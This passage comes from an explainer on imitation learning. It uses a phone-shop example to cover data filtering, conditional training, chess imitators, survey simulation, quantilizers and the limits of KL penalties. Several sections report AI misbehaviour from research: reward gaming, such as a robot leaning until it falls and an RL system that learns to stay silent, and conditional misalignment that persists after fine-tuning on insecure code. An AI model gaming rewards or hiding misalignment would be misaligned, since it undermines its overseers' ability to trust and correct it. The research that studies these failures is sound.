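where TV is the total variation distance. Dropping the shop's abusive reply makes the ordinary forward KL infinite, but this bound still limits the distance to 0.32. (The true distance is 0.05.) Once $c$ exceeds about 0.41, however, the bound is above 1 and says nothing, so it gives no assurance at the setting used for headlines.

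Loss truncation works for headlines because the invented facts are hard to predict. Like low temperature, it selects replies by likelihood. In the phone shop, the rarest 20% of replies are the excellent and the abusive ones, and dropping them leaves A at 62.5% and the rice myth at 37.5%.

### Labeling bad data instead of deleting it

Conditional training keeps all the data and marks its quality. Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence of the training text with an automatic classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict text given the marker, and they then sampled from it with the "good" marker in place. By Bayes' rule,

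$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})},$$

so the target is again $p$ times a weight, namely the chance that the judge calls $x$ good. If the judge marks A and C as good, a perfectly trained model gives 76.9% and 23.1%, exactly as with filtering. The difference is that the model also learns grammar, facts and the nature of bad replies from the rest of the file.

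"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text on all three tasks, but on two of them it reduced capability more than any other method. Both conditional training and filtering made the output somewhat less varied, but its variety did not collapse.

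Labeling the data from the start of training also worked better than labeling it late. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. But the same classifier labeled the training text and graded the results, so the scores don't reflect anything it misses. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad text, the scores kept rising through all ten rounds.

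Researchers were still pursuing the idea in late 2026, for instance in *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on conditional pretraining.

### The judge's mistakes become the target

All these methods copy the judge's preferences as faithfully as plain cloning copies the staff's habits. Suppose the judge believes the rice myth and ranks the replies B, C, A, D. Best-of-4 then raises the share of replies that repeat the myth from 30% to 76%, and best-of-16 raises it to 99.7%.

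Selecting by real outcomes can also mislead. Suppose the shop keeps only the replies after which the phone survived. Phones survive 80% of the time after A, 90% after C, and 60% after B or D. The myth's share falls only from 30% to 24%, because most phones put in rice survive.

*GradShield* (2026) shows how a judge's errors can pass into a model trained on the data it selects. The method uses a reference model to screen fine-tuning data for harmful examples. When the reference model was trained only on harmless data, the screened data produced safe models. After training on harmful examples, the reference model could no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, and new models trained on its selection became highly harmful.

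Random mistakes also matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They flipped some of the classifier's labels to test the effect of errors, and even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also discarded more useful text and lowered performance in general.

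It can also be unclear which examples to remove. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites an experiment on Olmo 3 that ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on seven unwanted behaviors. For six of the seven, deleting the top-ranked examples worked no better than deleting random ones. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on responses that are appropriate in their original context can still produce unsafe behavior in other contexts, so judging examples one by one may not be enough to prevent it.

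### Does a model need to have seen bad behavior?

Even with a perfect judge and plenty of data, deleting demonstrations of bad behavior might make a model behave worse, if it has to know what an insult is to avoid giving one.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with 1-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and varied the share of the data that came from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25%. They then applied several treatments to make the models less toxic. One of these, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one of their two tests.

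| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as forward KL predicts, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, but weak steering made it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with much less damage. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from its internal activity. They argue that exposure to toxic text gives the model a distinct concept of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else.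 The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan data made up around 10% of the training data, then shrank.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model on harmless math problems, which tends to erode safety, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
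|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Tagging harmful passages with a warning, and steering generation away from the tag, reduced the figure to about 8%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered training. With standard sampling, base models that never received them were the least safe, and those that received them after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

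These two papers support rewriting bad data more than filtering it out. They don't show that raw bad data is good for a model, because the best models were trained on corrected versions of it. The "safest text" category also excluded mildly sensitive material, so filtering removed more than examples of bad behavior.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. When individual medical words were blanked out of the pretraining data, the model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. Removing whole documents had the opposite effect, and that model barely distinguished the two kinds of question.

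They argue that this is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A model can recognize medicine as unfamiliar because it has never trained on the vocabulary. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model must have learned how people combine them to recognize it. They cite as evidence that their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly reports that filtering durably removes knowledge related to biological weapons but does not durably prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

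Keeping bad data also has risks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The malicious answers nearly disappeared from standard tests. They were ten times as frequent when the instructions set the model up for coding, though still only 0.41% of answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in a small artificial setting, that exposure to bad behavior in pretraining helped the effects of later bad training spread to other tasks, at least for behavior that was hard to learn.

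Much of the disagreement comes from treating a demonstration as a single unit. Each one pairs a situation with a response, and deleting it removes both. If the shop answered every rude customer abusively, deleting those exchanges would leave no examples of how to answer one. Replacing only the response keeps the situation in the data. Maini and colleagues did this with refusals, and *Correct, Don't Delete* tests it for fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's behavior more than only removing discussion of badly behaved AI.

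Developers still filter pretraining data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the pretraining text, then teaching safe behavior separately with data written for that purpose.

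## Which human behaviors does each kind of imitator inherit?

A faithful imitator learns people's mistakes along with the rest of their behavior, but it doesn't make them at a constant rate. It learns how often people give each response in a particular context, and the context often contains clues about who is responding. It is therefore most likely to make a mistake when the context suggests a person who would make it.

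Suppose technicians write half of the phone shop's replies and salespeople write the other half.

| Writer | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 60% | 10% | 28% | 2% |
| Salespeople | 40% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| All staff | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Someone who has just made a mistake about batteries | 42% | 46% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

The last row assumes that salespeople make such mistakes nine times as often as technicians, so the writer is a salesperson with a probability of 90%. An imitator trained on whole chats learns to weight the two groups accordingly:

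$$q(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{reply} \mid w),$$

where $w$ is the kind of writer. Nobody has to label the writers, because any use of the clue that improves prediction lowers the log loss. After the mistake about batteries, the rice myth becomes the most likely reply, and greedy decoding would give it every time.

### Chess players' mistakes

Records of online chess games include every position and move and each player's rating, and a chess program can measure how bad a move was. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) used such records to build Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. The networks predicted which move a person would make, rather than choosing the move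 most likely to win.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the openings and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each Maia network did best on players at or slightly above its own level, where its first choice matched the human move 51 to 53% of the time. Weakened versions of Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, matched 46%.

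Weakening a strong program did not make it err like a weak player. Even a version of Stockfish limited to the shallowest search was better at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 than those of players rated 1100. Maia predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, so human mistakes have enough of a pattern for an imitator to learn them. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined several human biases and found that Maia shares most of them, including a preference for captures and checks, but not the reluctance to move pieces backward.

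Later versions of Maia take the player's rating as an input. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained one network for all levels, then changed the rating while keeping the positions fixed. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered up to 6%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original on the same positions.

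Other clues matter besides the rating. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks and gave only one of them the clock times and the players' speed of play. They sampled moves from both at temperature 1 in positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. A blunder is a move that seriously damages the player's chances.

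| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network that sees the clock | 11.4% |
| The same network, given a comfortable clock and pace | 9.0% |
| Network that can't see the clock | 9.5% |

The boards were identical in every row, so the difference between the second and third rows comes entirely from the time information the network received. The network without a clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it played too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they were short of it. Similarly, an imitator that had no information about the employee's mistake about batteries would imitate the average of all staff.

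Access to the clock improved overall move prediction by only 0.73 percentage points, from 55.46% to 56.19%. That figure doesn't capture most of the difference in how the two networks err.

### Popular falsehoods

The rice myth is an imitative falsehood, which *TruthfulQA* (2021) defines as a false answer that is likely under the model's training distribution. The benchmark has 38 categories of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its examples include false answers by GPT-3, OpenAI's large text predictor at the time.

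Better training affects imitative falsehoods differently from ordinary errors. If a model says that rice is a kind of fish, it has failed to imitate people, and a larger model will probably do better. But a model that says rice dries out phones has imitated people correctly, so *TruthfulQA* predicts "inverse scaling" on questions about such misconceptions, meaning that larger models should give more false answers because they fit human text more closely.

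That prediction is about models trained to predict text. Today's assistants also go through post-training that rewards accurate answers, so the 2021 results are a poor guide to how often they repeat myths. Some evidence suggests that assistants now have trouble reproducing false beliefs even when that is the task. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how groups of people answered survey and experiment questions. On a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs, even the best models did very poorly, often worse than a guess that every answer is equally common. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment training inhibits models from simulating such views. This result doesn't measure how truthful assistants are, because the models were predicting other people's answers rather than giving their own.

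### Buggy code that leads to more bugs

A programmer who has made one mistake is more likely than average to make another. A model that has learned this will write worse code after seeing bad code, even if it can write better.

OpenAI observed this in Codex, an early code model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes prompts that contained subtle bugs, such as loops that ran one step too far, alongside an instruction to write correct code. Codex produced more bugs after these prompts than after prompts with good code. According to the paper, confusion from prompts unlike the training data probably explains little of this difference, since public code contains plenty of similar mistakes.

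*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that the gap grew with model size. Larger models wrote more correct code after either kind of prompt, but improved more when the prompt had no bugs. The paper calls this unwanted imitation. Buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code in the training data, so a model predicts well by continuing the bugs.

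Newer models still do worse when they start from faulty code. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on reused code that contained bugs because it didn't fit its new surroundings. The models either adapted the faulty code or completed the missing part from scratch.

| Model | Correct on the first attempt, with the bugs present | Correct on the first attempt, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 68.7% |
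| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2% | 71.1% |

Across all the models tested, the bugs reduced the success rate by an average of 23% in relative terms, and the models would have done better without the code meant to help them.

Coding agents, which read through a project before adding to it, face the same problem on a larger scale. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares agents in copies of a project that differ only in whether the related code is secure, and concludes that agents carry weaknesses from the existing code into the code they write. It also cites earlier findings that telling a model to ignore defective code helps only partly.

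Two kinds of imitation could produce these results. A model may infer that the author is careless and write as a careless author would. Or it may copy a flaw because it follows the project's conventions, as careful programmers also do. The Codex prompts fit the first explanation better, because projects don't adopt off-by-one errors as a convention. The experiment with coding agents fits the second, because the insecure code and the new code use related patterns. An experiment that planted bugs unrelated to the new task could help distinguish the two explanations.

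Models can also inherit specific bugs from specific programs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that programmers had later fixed in well-known Java projects. They gave each model the code before each faulty line and compared the next line it wrote with the original bug and the fix. On average, a model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. GPT-4o reproduced the exact fix 27.7% of the time and the exact bug 27.8% of the time.

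GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug exactly in 83% of its buggy lines, while Gemma-7B, a smaller model, did so in only 15%. Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches to memorization, which is plausible because these projects are public and the faulty versions remain in their revision histories. But some of the matches may be coincidental, because a competent programmer wrote the faulty line and another programmer, or a good imitation of one, might well write it again. Guo and colleagues also judged lines by their similarity to the bug and the fix instead of running them, and the models they tested are now well behind the best coding agents.

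### What mode seeking removes and keeps

A faithful imitator reproduces all of these mistakes at roughly the human rate. The phone shop results in earlier sections show how the main ways of narrowing the imitator affect each reply.

| Reply | Exact copy | Temperature 0.5 | Always the most common | B and D deleted from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, adequate | 50% | 68.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
| B, popular but false | 30% | 24.7% | 0 | 0 |
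| C, excellent | 15% | 6.2% | 0 | 23.1% |
| D, abusive | 5% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

Sampling at low temperature and always giving the most common reply both favor popular choices. This removes scattered errors, as it did in the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from. Tang and colleagues found that the worse a human move was, the harder it was for their models to predict. They attribute this to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes bad moves more random than good ones.

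Choosing the most common behavior doesn't remove errors that most people share. The original Maia always outputs the move it predicts is most likely for players at a given level, even when that move is a blunder, so lowering the temperature would not remove those blunders. Guo and colleagues found something similar in code when they had each model write several versions of a line and chose the version most similar to the others, which amounts to a majority vote. The output became more consistent, but the error rate hardly changed.

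Context can make a minority error the most common reply. In the table above, always giving the most common reply eliminates the rice myth, but only because A is more common across all staff. After the mistake about batteries, the myth has 46% of the probability. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to 53% and lowers the excellent reply from 4.6% to 0.5%. Low temperature therefore makes an imitator more dependent on what the context implies about the writer.

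Selecting by quality can remove a popular error and keep a rare good reply if the judge can tell them apart. Setting a high rating in Maia-2 has a similar effect to the "good" marker in conditional training, because the model then imitates people who tend to play well. The resulting move may be one that beginners rarely find, whereas lowering the temperature at a low rating favors the beginners' most popular move.

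Scores that count exact matches can hide these differences. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compared three chess imitators on 28,000 positions from fast games. Each imitator's first choice matched the human move about 57% of the time, a statistical tie, but their grades for playing at the right strength were 81, 56 and 48 out of 100. Marcus developed the bot with the highest grade, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but bots can certainly match human moves equally often and still differ in how well they play at the right strength. A bot that plays well 95% of the time and makes a bizarre blunder the other 5% would still match many human moves, but it would make about two such blunders in a 40-move game.

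The same comparison gives a sense of how varied human play is. The most accurate of the three bots gave the human's actual move a geometric mean probability of 27.9% across positions, which is a log loss of 1.84 bits per move. This is not far above the 1.65 bits of entropy in the phone shop's replies. Part of the loss comes from the bot's own error, but part comes from real disagreement among players of the same rating.

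### Simulated survey respondents

Sometimes the user wants to reproduce the disagreement. A pollster might use a language model to estimate how the public would answer a new question, and a psychologist might use one to try out an experiment before recruiting people. If the shop's four replies were opinions, an imitator that always gave A would be useless for either purpose, even if A was sensible.

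*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its answers implied an approval rating of more than 99% for Joe Biden, then the US president. Low-temperature sampling can distort opinions as much. If 80% of a group approve of a politician, a model that matches the group at a temperature of 1 will express approval 99% of the time at 0.3.

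*SimBench* measures the problem across 20 collections of data from surveys, economic games, moral dilemmas and personality tests. A model's score on a question is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(p,q)}{\text{TV}(p,u)}\right),$$

where $p$ contains the human shares, $q$ contains the model's predicted shares, and $u$ treats all answers as equally common. A perfect prediction scores 100, and treating all answers as equally common scores 0. (For stability, the benchmark replaces the denominator with its average over each collection.) If the phone shop were a survey question, an exact copy of the staff would score 100, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would score 38, and the filtered imitator would score −17. Always giving A would score −67.

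Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The best base model scored 15.9. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference to its score. Scores rose with model size, and these models are old by late 2026, so current models may do better.

Models were better at predicting the opinions people state than the choices they make, for instance between gambles or in moral dilemmas. This matters for simulated experiments, which often study choices.

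Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests, to see what post-training does. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, measured by entropy as a fraction of its maximum. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, the base models did better. The phone shop, at 0.82, would be close to the level where the benefit disappears.

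Hu and colleagues attribute this to the switch from forward KL in pre-training to reverse KL in reinforcement learning. They estimated statistically that the reduced entropy from tuning lowered the average score by 1.7 points, while tuning's other effects, probably including better understanding of the task, raised it by 6.5.

The pattern is clear, but the experiment doesn't establish this explanation. A base model that spreads its predictions too widely would do well on divided questions simply because people's answers there are close to evenly spread, and it would do badly where people agree. Comparing it with any sharper model would produce much the same downward slope, regardless of why that model was sharper.

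Hu and colleagues read off the probability base models gave each answer, but they asked tuned models to write down percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this worked much better than reading off their probabilities. These percentages describe other people, and a model can describe a divided public accurately while always giving the same answer itself. A pollster using an assistant would therefore do better to ask for percentages than to ask the question a thousand times and count the answers.

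Five leading models were worse at simulating particular groups than the general population. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, the models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points when the prompt specified a group. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points).

A simulator can match the public's share of answers on every question and still produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose 30% of the public answer yes to both of two related questions and everyone else answers no to both. A simulator that draws each answer independently gets the right 30% on each question, but 42% of its simulated respondents say yes to one and no to the other. *SimBench* scores one question at a time, so it can't detect this error. A simulator that bases each answer on its earlier ones can avoid the error in principle,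 because the earlier answers give information about who is responding.

An alternative is to train a model directly on people's choices. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary assistant version of the same model. Both beat the base model. The assistant did well where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Hu and colleagues suggest that better simulators will need to combine these two strengths.

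### Simulated beginners

Developers also use models to simulate people with limited skills, for example to test a lesson on simulated students before teaching it to real ones. It then matters whether the imitator lacks the knowledge a beginner lacks or only makes a beginner's mistakes.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* by collecting more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to the lowest rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. When set to play like a beginner, the model still represented the threat internally but chose a move that didn't address it.

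Jiao and colleagues tested whether that information could support better play by retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Retraining could have given the model a new ability instead of exposing one it already had. To address this, Jiao and colleagues trained the final layer only on internal activity from the highest rating setting, and most of the improvement carried over to lower settings. They also amplified internal features related to the relevant concept without retraining. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. But they chose positions that the model could solve at a high rating, so the results don't show that it has a hidden ability to find the best move in every position.

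In an earlier test by Tang and colleagues, Maia-2's internal activity carried more information about Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position at higher ratings, but no more information about simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen. The imitation of a beginner may therefore include a beginner's poor judgment of who is winning, but not a beginner's blindness to individual threats. Pointing out a missed threat might help a real student, but a simulated student that has already detected the threat could be a poor test of that lesson.

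## Which kind of imitation better limits rare harmful acts?

Some acts are so harmful that an imitator's builder cares mainly about how often they happen. Suppose that in one reply in a million, the phone shop's staff tell a customer to pry out the wet battery with a knife, which can start a fire. The builder wants to know how often the imitator might give the same reply, but knows only that its divergence from the staff is small, not where the two differ.

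### What a small divergence guarantees

Let $\epsilon$ be the staff's probability of giving the knife reply and $x$ the imitator's. Lumping all the other replies together can't increase a KL divergence, so if the full divergence is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{forward: } \epsilon\log\frac{\epsilon}{x} + (1-\epsilon)\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-x} \le \delta, \qquad \text{reverse: } x\log\frac{x}{\epsilon} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-\epsilon} \le \delta.$$

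When $\epsilon$ is tiny, the forward condition becomes roughly $x \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$, which doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. The reverse condition becomes roughly $x\left(\log\frac{x}{\epsilon} - 1\right) \le \delta$, so the largest possible $x$ shrinks as the act becomes rarer among people, but only slowly, because of the logarithm. The table gives the largest possible $x$ for a divergence of 0.01 nats. The last column shows the effect of capping the ratio $x/\epsilon$ at 10 instead.

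| How often people do it | Forward KL of 0.01 | Reverse KL of 0.01 | Ratio of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 100 million |
| Never | 1 in 100 | never | never |

These are worst cases, not predictions. An imitator reaches the forward limit by copying the staff 99% of the time and giving the knife reply the other 1%, much like the earlier imitator that recommended a microwave. The reverse KL of this mixture of staff and knife replies would be about 0.08 nats, eight times the limit in the table.

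Reverse KL therefore protects better, and completely against acts that people never commit. For acts that people commit rarely, neither direction gives much assurance. Guaranteeing a rate no higher than 1 in 100,000 for the knife reply would require a forward KL below 7 millionths of a nat or a reverse KL below 14 millionths. Measuring even the log loss to within 7 millionths of a nat would take about 7 billion saved replies.

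The guarantees also weaken over many decisions, because the divergences add up. In a run of 100 decisions, a divergence of 0.01 nats per decision totals 1 nat. If people cause some disaster in one such run in a million, the imitator might cause it in 63% of runs under forward KL and about 10% under reverse KL.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer caps the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes the procedure. The system starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and ranks them by expected outcome. It then picks at random from the top fraction $f$, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

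The bound follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$q(a) = \frac{P(a \text{ is drawn and falls in the top fraction})}{f} \le \frac{p(a)}{f}.$$

With $f = 10\%$, a quantilizer gives the knife reply at most once in 100,000 replies. This holds even if the ranking mistakenly puts the knife reply first, in which case a system that always chose the top-ranked action would give it to every customer. (Ordinary quality filtering has the same bound, for the same reason.)

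A quantilizer can differ greatly from people by other measures. At $f = 10\%$, its reverse KL can reach $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, which is 230 times the limit in the table. A system limited only by a reverse KL of 2.3 nats could give the knife reply one time in five, because it could concentrate its whole departure from human behavior on that single act, whereas a quantilizer has to spread its departure over a tenth of everything people do.

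If each action has a hidden harm that the ranking misses, the bound also limits the expected harm to $1/f$ times the human level. No other strategy with the same limit on harm does better by the ranking. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this guarantee requires the hidden part of an action's value to have an upper limit. If hidden benefits can be as large as hidden harms, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard low-ranking behavior that was preventing disasters. For example, if the ranking gives no credit for safety warnings and 10% of replies leave them out, a quantilizer might leave them out every time.

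Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks whose scores a system could exploit. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, built by cloning only the higher-scoring human runs, beat the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. None of the tasks included a rare catastrophe, so the results show more about exploiting a score than about the bound.

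### Harm built from ordinary steps

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound applies to each choice separately, so the allowed ratios multiply over a series of choices. Suppose starting a fire requires six steps, each of which people take 10% of the time, independently. People then start the fire once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $f = 10\%$ that ranks these steps highly can take every one with certainty, so it starts the fire every time without exceeding its limit at any step.

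Applying the limit once, to whole plans, would restore the bound of 1 in 100,000. The system would then need good estimates of how likely people are to carry out each complete plan, and useful plans may be rare in that distribution. A quantilizer also needs the human probabilities, which in practice come from a learned imitator. If a cloned imitator gives the knife reply once in 100 replies, a quantilizer built on that imitator can give it once in ten.

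### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Errors like these are most likely in situations that the demonstrations cover poorly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help in such situations. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

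Suppose the imitator can't tell whether it is copying the technicians or the salespeople from the previous section.

| | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 60% | 10% | 28% | 2% | |
| Salespeople | 40% | 50% | 2% | 8% | |
| Cautious imitator | 40% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 46% |

If either model assigns a reply zero probability, the imitator never gives that reply on its own. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator chooses each action no more often than the demonstrator would. An action's total probability, including the cases where the demonstrator takes over, is at most $1 + \theta$ times the demonstrator's probability, where $\theta$ is the chance of asking. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, the knife reply is at most twice as likely in a single decision as it is among the staff.

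These factors multiply over a long run, so the method's safety depends on the imitator asking for help less and less often. The paper proves that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite, so requests for help must become rarer. It also proves that acts sufficiently unlikely for the demonstrator remain unlikely for the imitator. The reverse KL over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so its average per step falls toward zero.

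The constants in these proofs are enormous. In the paper's example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of $\theta^3$ is around $10^{50}$. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, which was roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. The method also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

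### Why a KL limit to a learned imitator can fail

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning while penalizing its reverse KL from an imitator of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail because a model can have a small KL divergence from the imitator, and the imitator a small one from people, while the model has a large one from people. The earlier imitator that recommended a microwave in 1% of its replies had a tiny forward KL from the staff. A trained system that copied it exactly would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite reverse KL from the staff.

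Reinforcement learning can then amplify the imitator's mistake. If the imitator does something with probability $p$, making it certain requires a KL divergence from the imitator of $\log\frac{1}{p}$ nats. A system rewarded for a mistake that the imitator makes one time in 100 can therefore make it every time with a divergence of only 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats would let the system always do anything the imitator does at least once in 22,026 times.

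The paper's main theorem explains why a careful imitator would make such mistakes. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian learner that predicts human behavior by weighting every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones. For each program that predicts people well, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, then predicts whatever actions earn the highest reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the first one's weight. Past data can't separate the two, since their predictions have been identical so far. When the event happens, a trained system can follow the second program for a penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

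No real model is an ideal Bayesian learner, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. Their system wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's side. The system earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and its total KL from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. With the larger limit, it learned to write nothing. The student then also wrote nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

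The system with the 10-nat limit was less consistently silent. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, which suggests that the system was further from people than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose untrained Mixtral over the 20-nat system 89% of the time. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that a system can adopt a simple and unusual habit with only a small KL divergence. Making the conversations longer without raising the limit didn't make silence less frequent, so the total KL over a conversation is a better guide than the KL per token.

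The proposed remedy is to measure KL from the cautious imitator described above. While its assumptions hold, its probabilities never exceed the human ones, so a system within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of people. Nobody has a practical version for large models. Even a perfect version would fully protect only against acts that people never commit, since a system within 10 nats of people could still give the one-in-a-million knife reply about three-quarters of the time. A limit on total variation would be weaker still, because a distance of 0.01 lets a system move 1% of its probability onto any act, including one that people never commit.

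### Christiano's objection to mimicry

Imitation is appealing because a copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts it in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. He argues that this fails when the imitator lacks some human ability. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person would. The robot's best imitation, by many natural definitions, is to knock them over every time.

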